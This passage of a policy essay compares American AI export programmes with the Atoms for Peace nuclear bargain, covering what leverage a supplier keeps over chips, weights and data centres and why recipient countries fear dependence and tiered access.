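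A second supplier makes it harder for the first to impose conditions, as the United States learned in the nuclear trade. After India's nuclear test, Congress required buyers to open all their nuclear plants to inspectors. When India refused, the United States stopped supplying fuel for the power station at Tarapur, which American loans had largely paid for, and France took its place. More recently, the United States has asked some buyers to give up enrichment and reprocessing. Nephew and Bowen (2025), in *Updating the ‘Atoms for Peace’ bargain for the new nuclear age*, report that only the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan have accepted this "gold standard". Miller advises against insisting on it, since buyers can turn to Russia.

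Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI agreement gives a country American chips and models worth 100 to it, and that keeping its safety promises reduces that value by 30, to 70. The country will keep the promises if its best alternative is worth 20, but it does better to break them if China offers something worth 80 without conditions.

Free Chinese models about three months behind the best American ones make the alternative to American AI more attractive. Huawei's limited chip output makes it less attractive, because a country that downloads a Chinese model still needs chips to run it for millions of people. American leverage therefore depends more on chips and data centres than on models, and O'Keefe noted that it would weaken if China built an independent chip industry.

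### What a supplier can take back

Inspectors can keep watch on a reactor, but the supplier cannot switch it off from abroad. With AI, the supplier's power after delivery depends on what it has delivered:

| What the country receives | Nearest nuclear counterpart | What the supplier can do if the country breaks its promises |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model on the supplier's computers | Electricity from a plant across the border | Cut off access at once |
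| A data centre with imported chips | A reactor that runs on imported fuel | Refuse repairs, updates and new chips |
| A copy of the model's weights | No close counterpart | Very little |
| Training for engineers | Training for nuclear scientists | Nothing |

Remote access to an AI model gives the supplier more control than the United States had over the reactors it exported under Atoms for Peace. If Iran had rented time on a reactor in Illinois, the United States could have cut off access the day the alliance collapsed. Sharing a model's weights gives the supplier less control than exporting a reactor, because the recipient can copy them.

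Data centres in the recipient's country fall between the two. The Institute for Progress' *America’s AI Exports Program* recommends that the programme offer cloud services run by American companies, and use local data centres with "confidential computing" where buyers insist on sovereignty. Confidential computing keeps data and models encrypted even while a chip processes them, so it can hide a customer's records from the supplier and the supplier's weights from the customer. A determined government that has the machines might still get past these protections.

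Cutting off supplies would also affect AI differently. A power reactor stops when its fuel runs out, usually within a couple of years, but an AI model keeps working as long as its chips do, though it falls further behind newer models. A country that wants the latest abilities will care about losing updates, but one whose model is already good enough for its secret police may not.

### What recipients promise and what they fear

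A country that joined the Nonproliferation Treaty gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspectors. Under O'Keefe's plan, a recipient country would regulate its AI developers. The White House's account of the American packages lists no comparable promise. Buyers still have to obey export rules, which are mainly meant to keep American chips from being diverted to China. The think tank CNAS (2025) also recommended security measures for American-backed data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, partly to keep either country from overtaking the United States in compute. Such terms protect the supplier's position but do not commit the recipient to using AI safely.

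Some recipients worry most about dependence, because the remote control that makes AI safer to share also makes it risky to rely on. Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, write that Europeans and others fear the United States could use a "kill switch" on their AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement. Eleven days after the brief appeared, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. The order targeted a company, not a foreign government, but it made the fear harder to dismiss.

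Kratsios addressed this concern in New Delhi, saying that partners could keep sensitive data within their borders, that the United States did not want to lock them into its vendors, and that they should seek "strategic autonomy" rather than full self-sufficiency. Storing data locally protects a country's records but not its supply of chips and updates. CSIS reports that developing countries fear "digital colonialism", in which they depend on foreign models they cannot adapt or replace. Many also lack basic infrastructure. Only a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access, and data centres would compete for the electricity that Eisenhower hoped nuclear power would provide.

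Non-nuclear countries have similar complaints about the nuclear bargain. Nephew and Bowen say these countries have an "arguably justified" sense that a cartel governs their access to a valuable technology. India never signed the treaty, and it criticised the system as discriminatory while building its own weapons (Weiss, 2010, *India and the NPT*). In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

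The closest AI equivalent was the now-withdrawn Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). India was in the middle group, so its officials had an obvious reason to compare the framework with the treaty's two classes of states, but no government's officials appear to have done so publicly. Scott and Pan do invoke the treaty, but as an example of the unifying purpose they say Washington should offer its partners.

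The treaty's classes are at least fixed, and the five recognised nuclear powers made promises to the other members. The United States drew up the AI tiers alone and soon dropped them. It had promised the lower-tier countries nothing in return, and they had no treaty conference where they could object.
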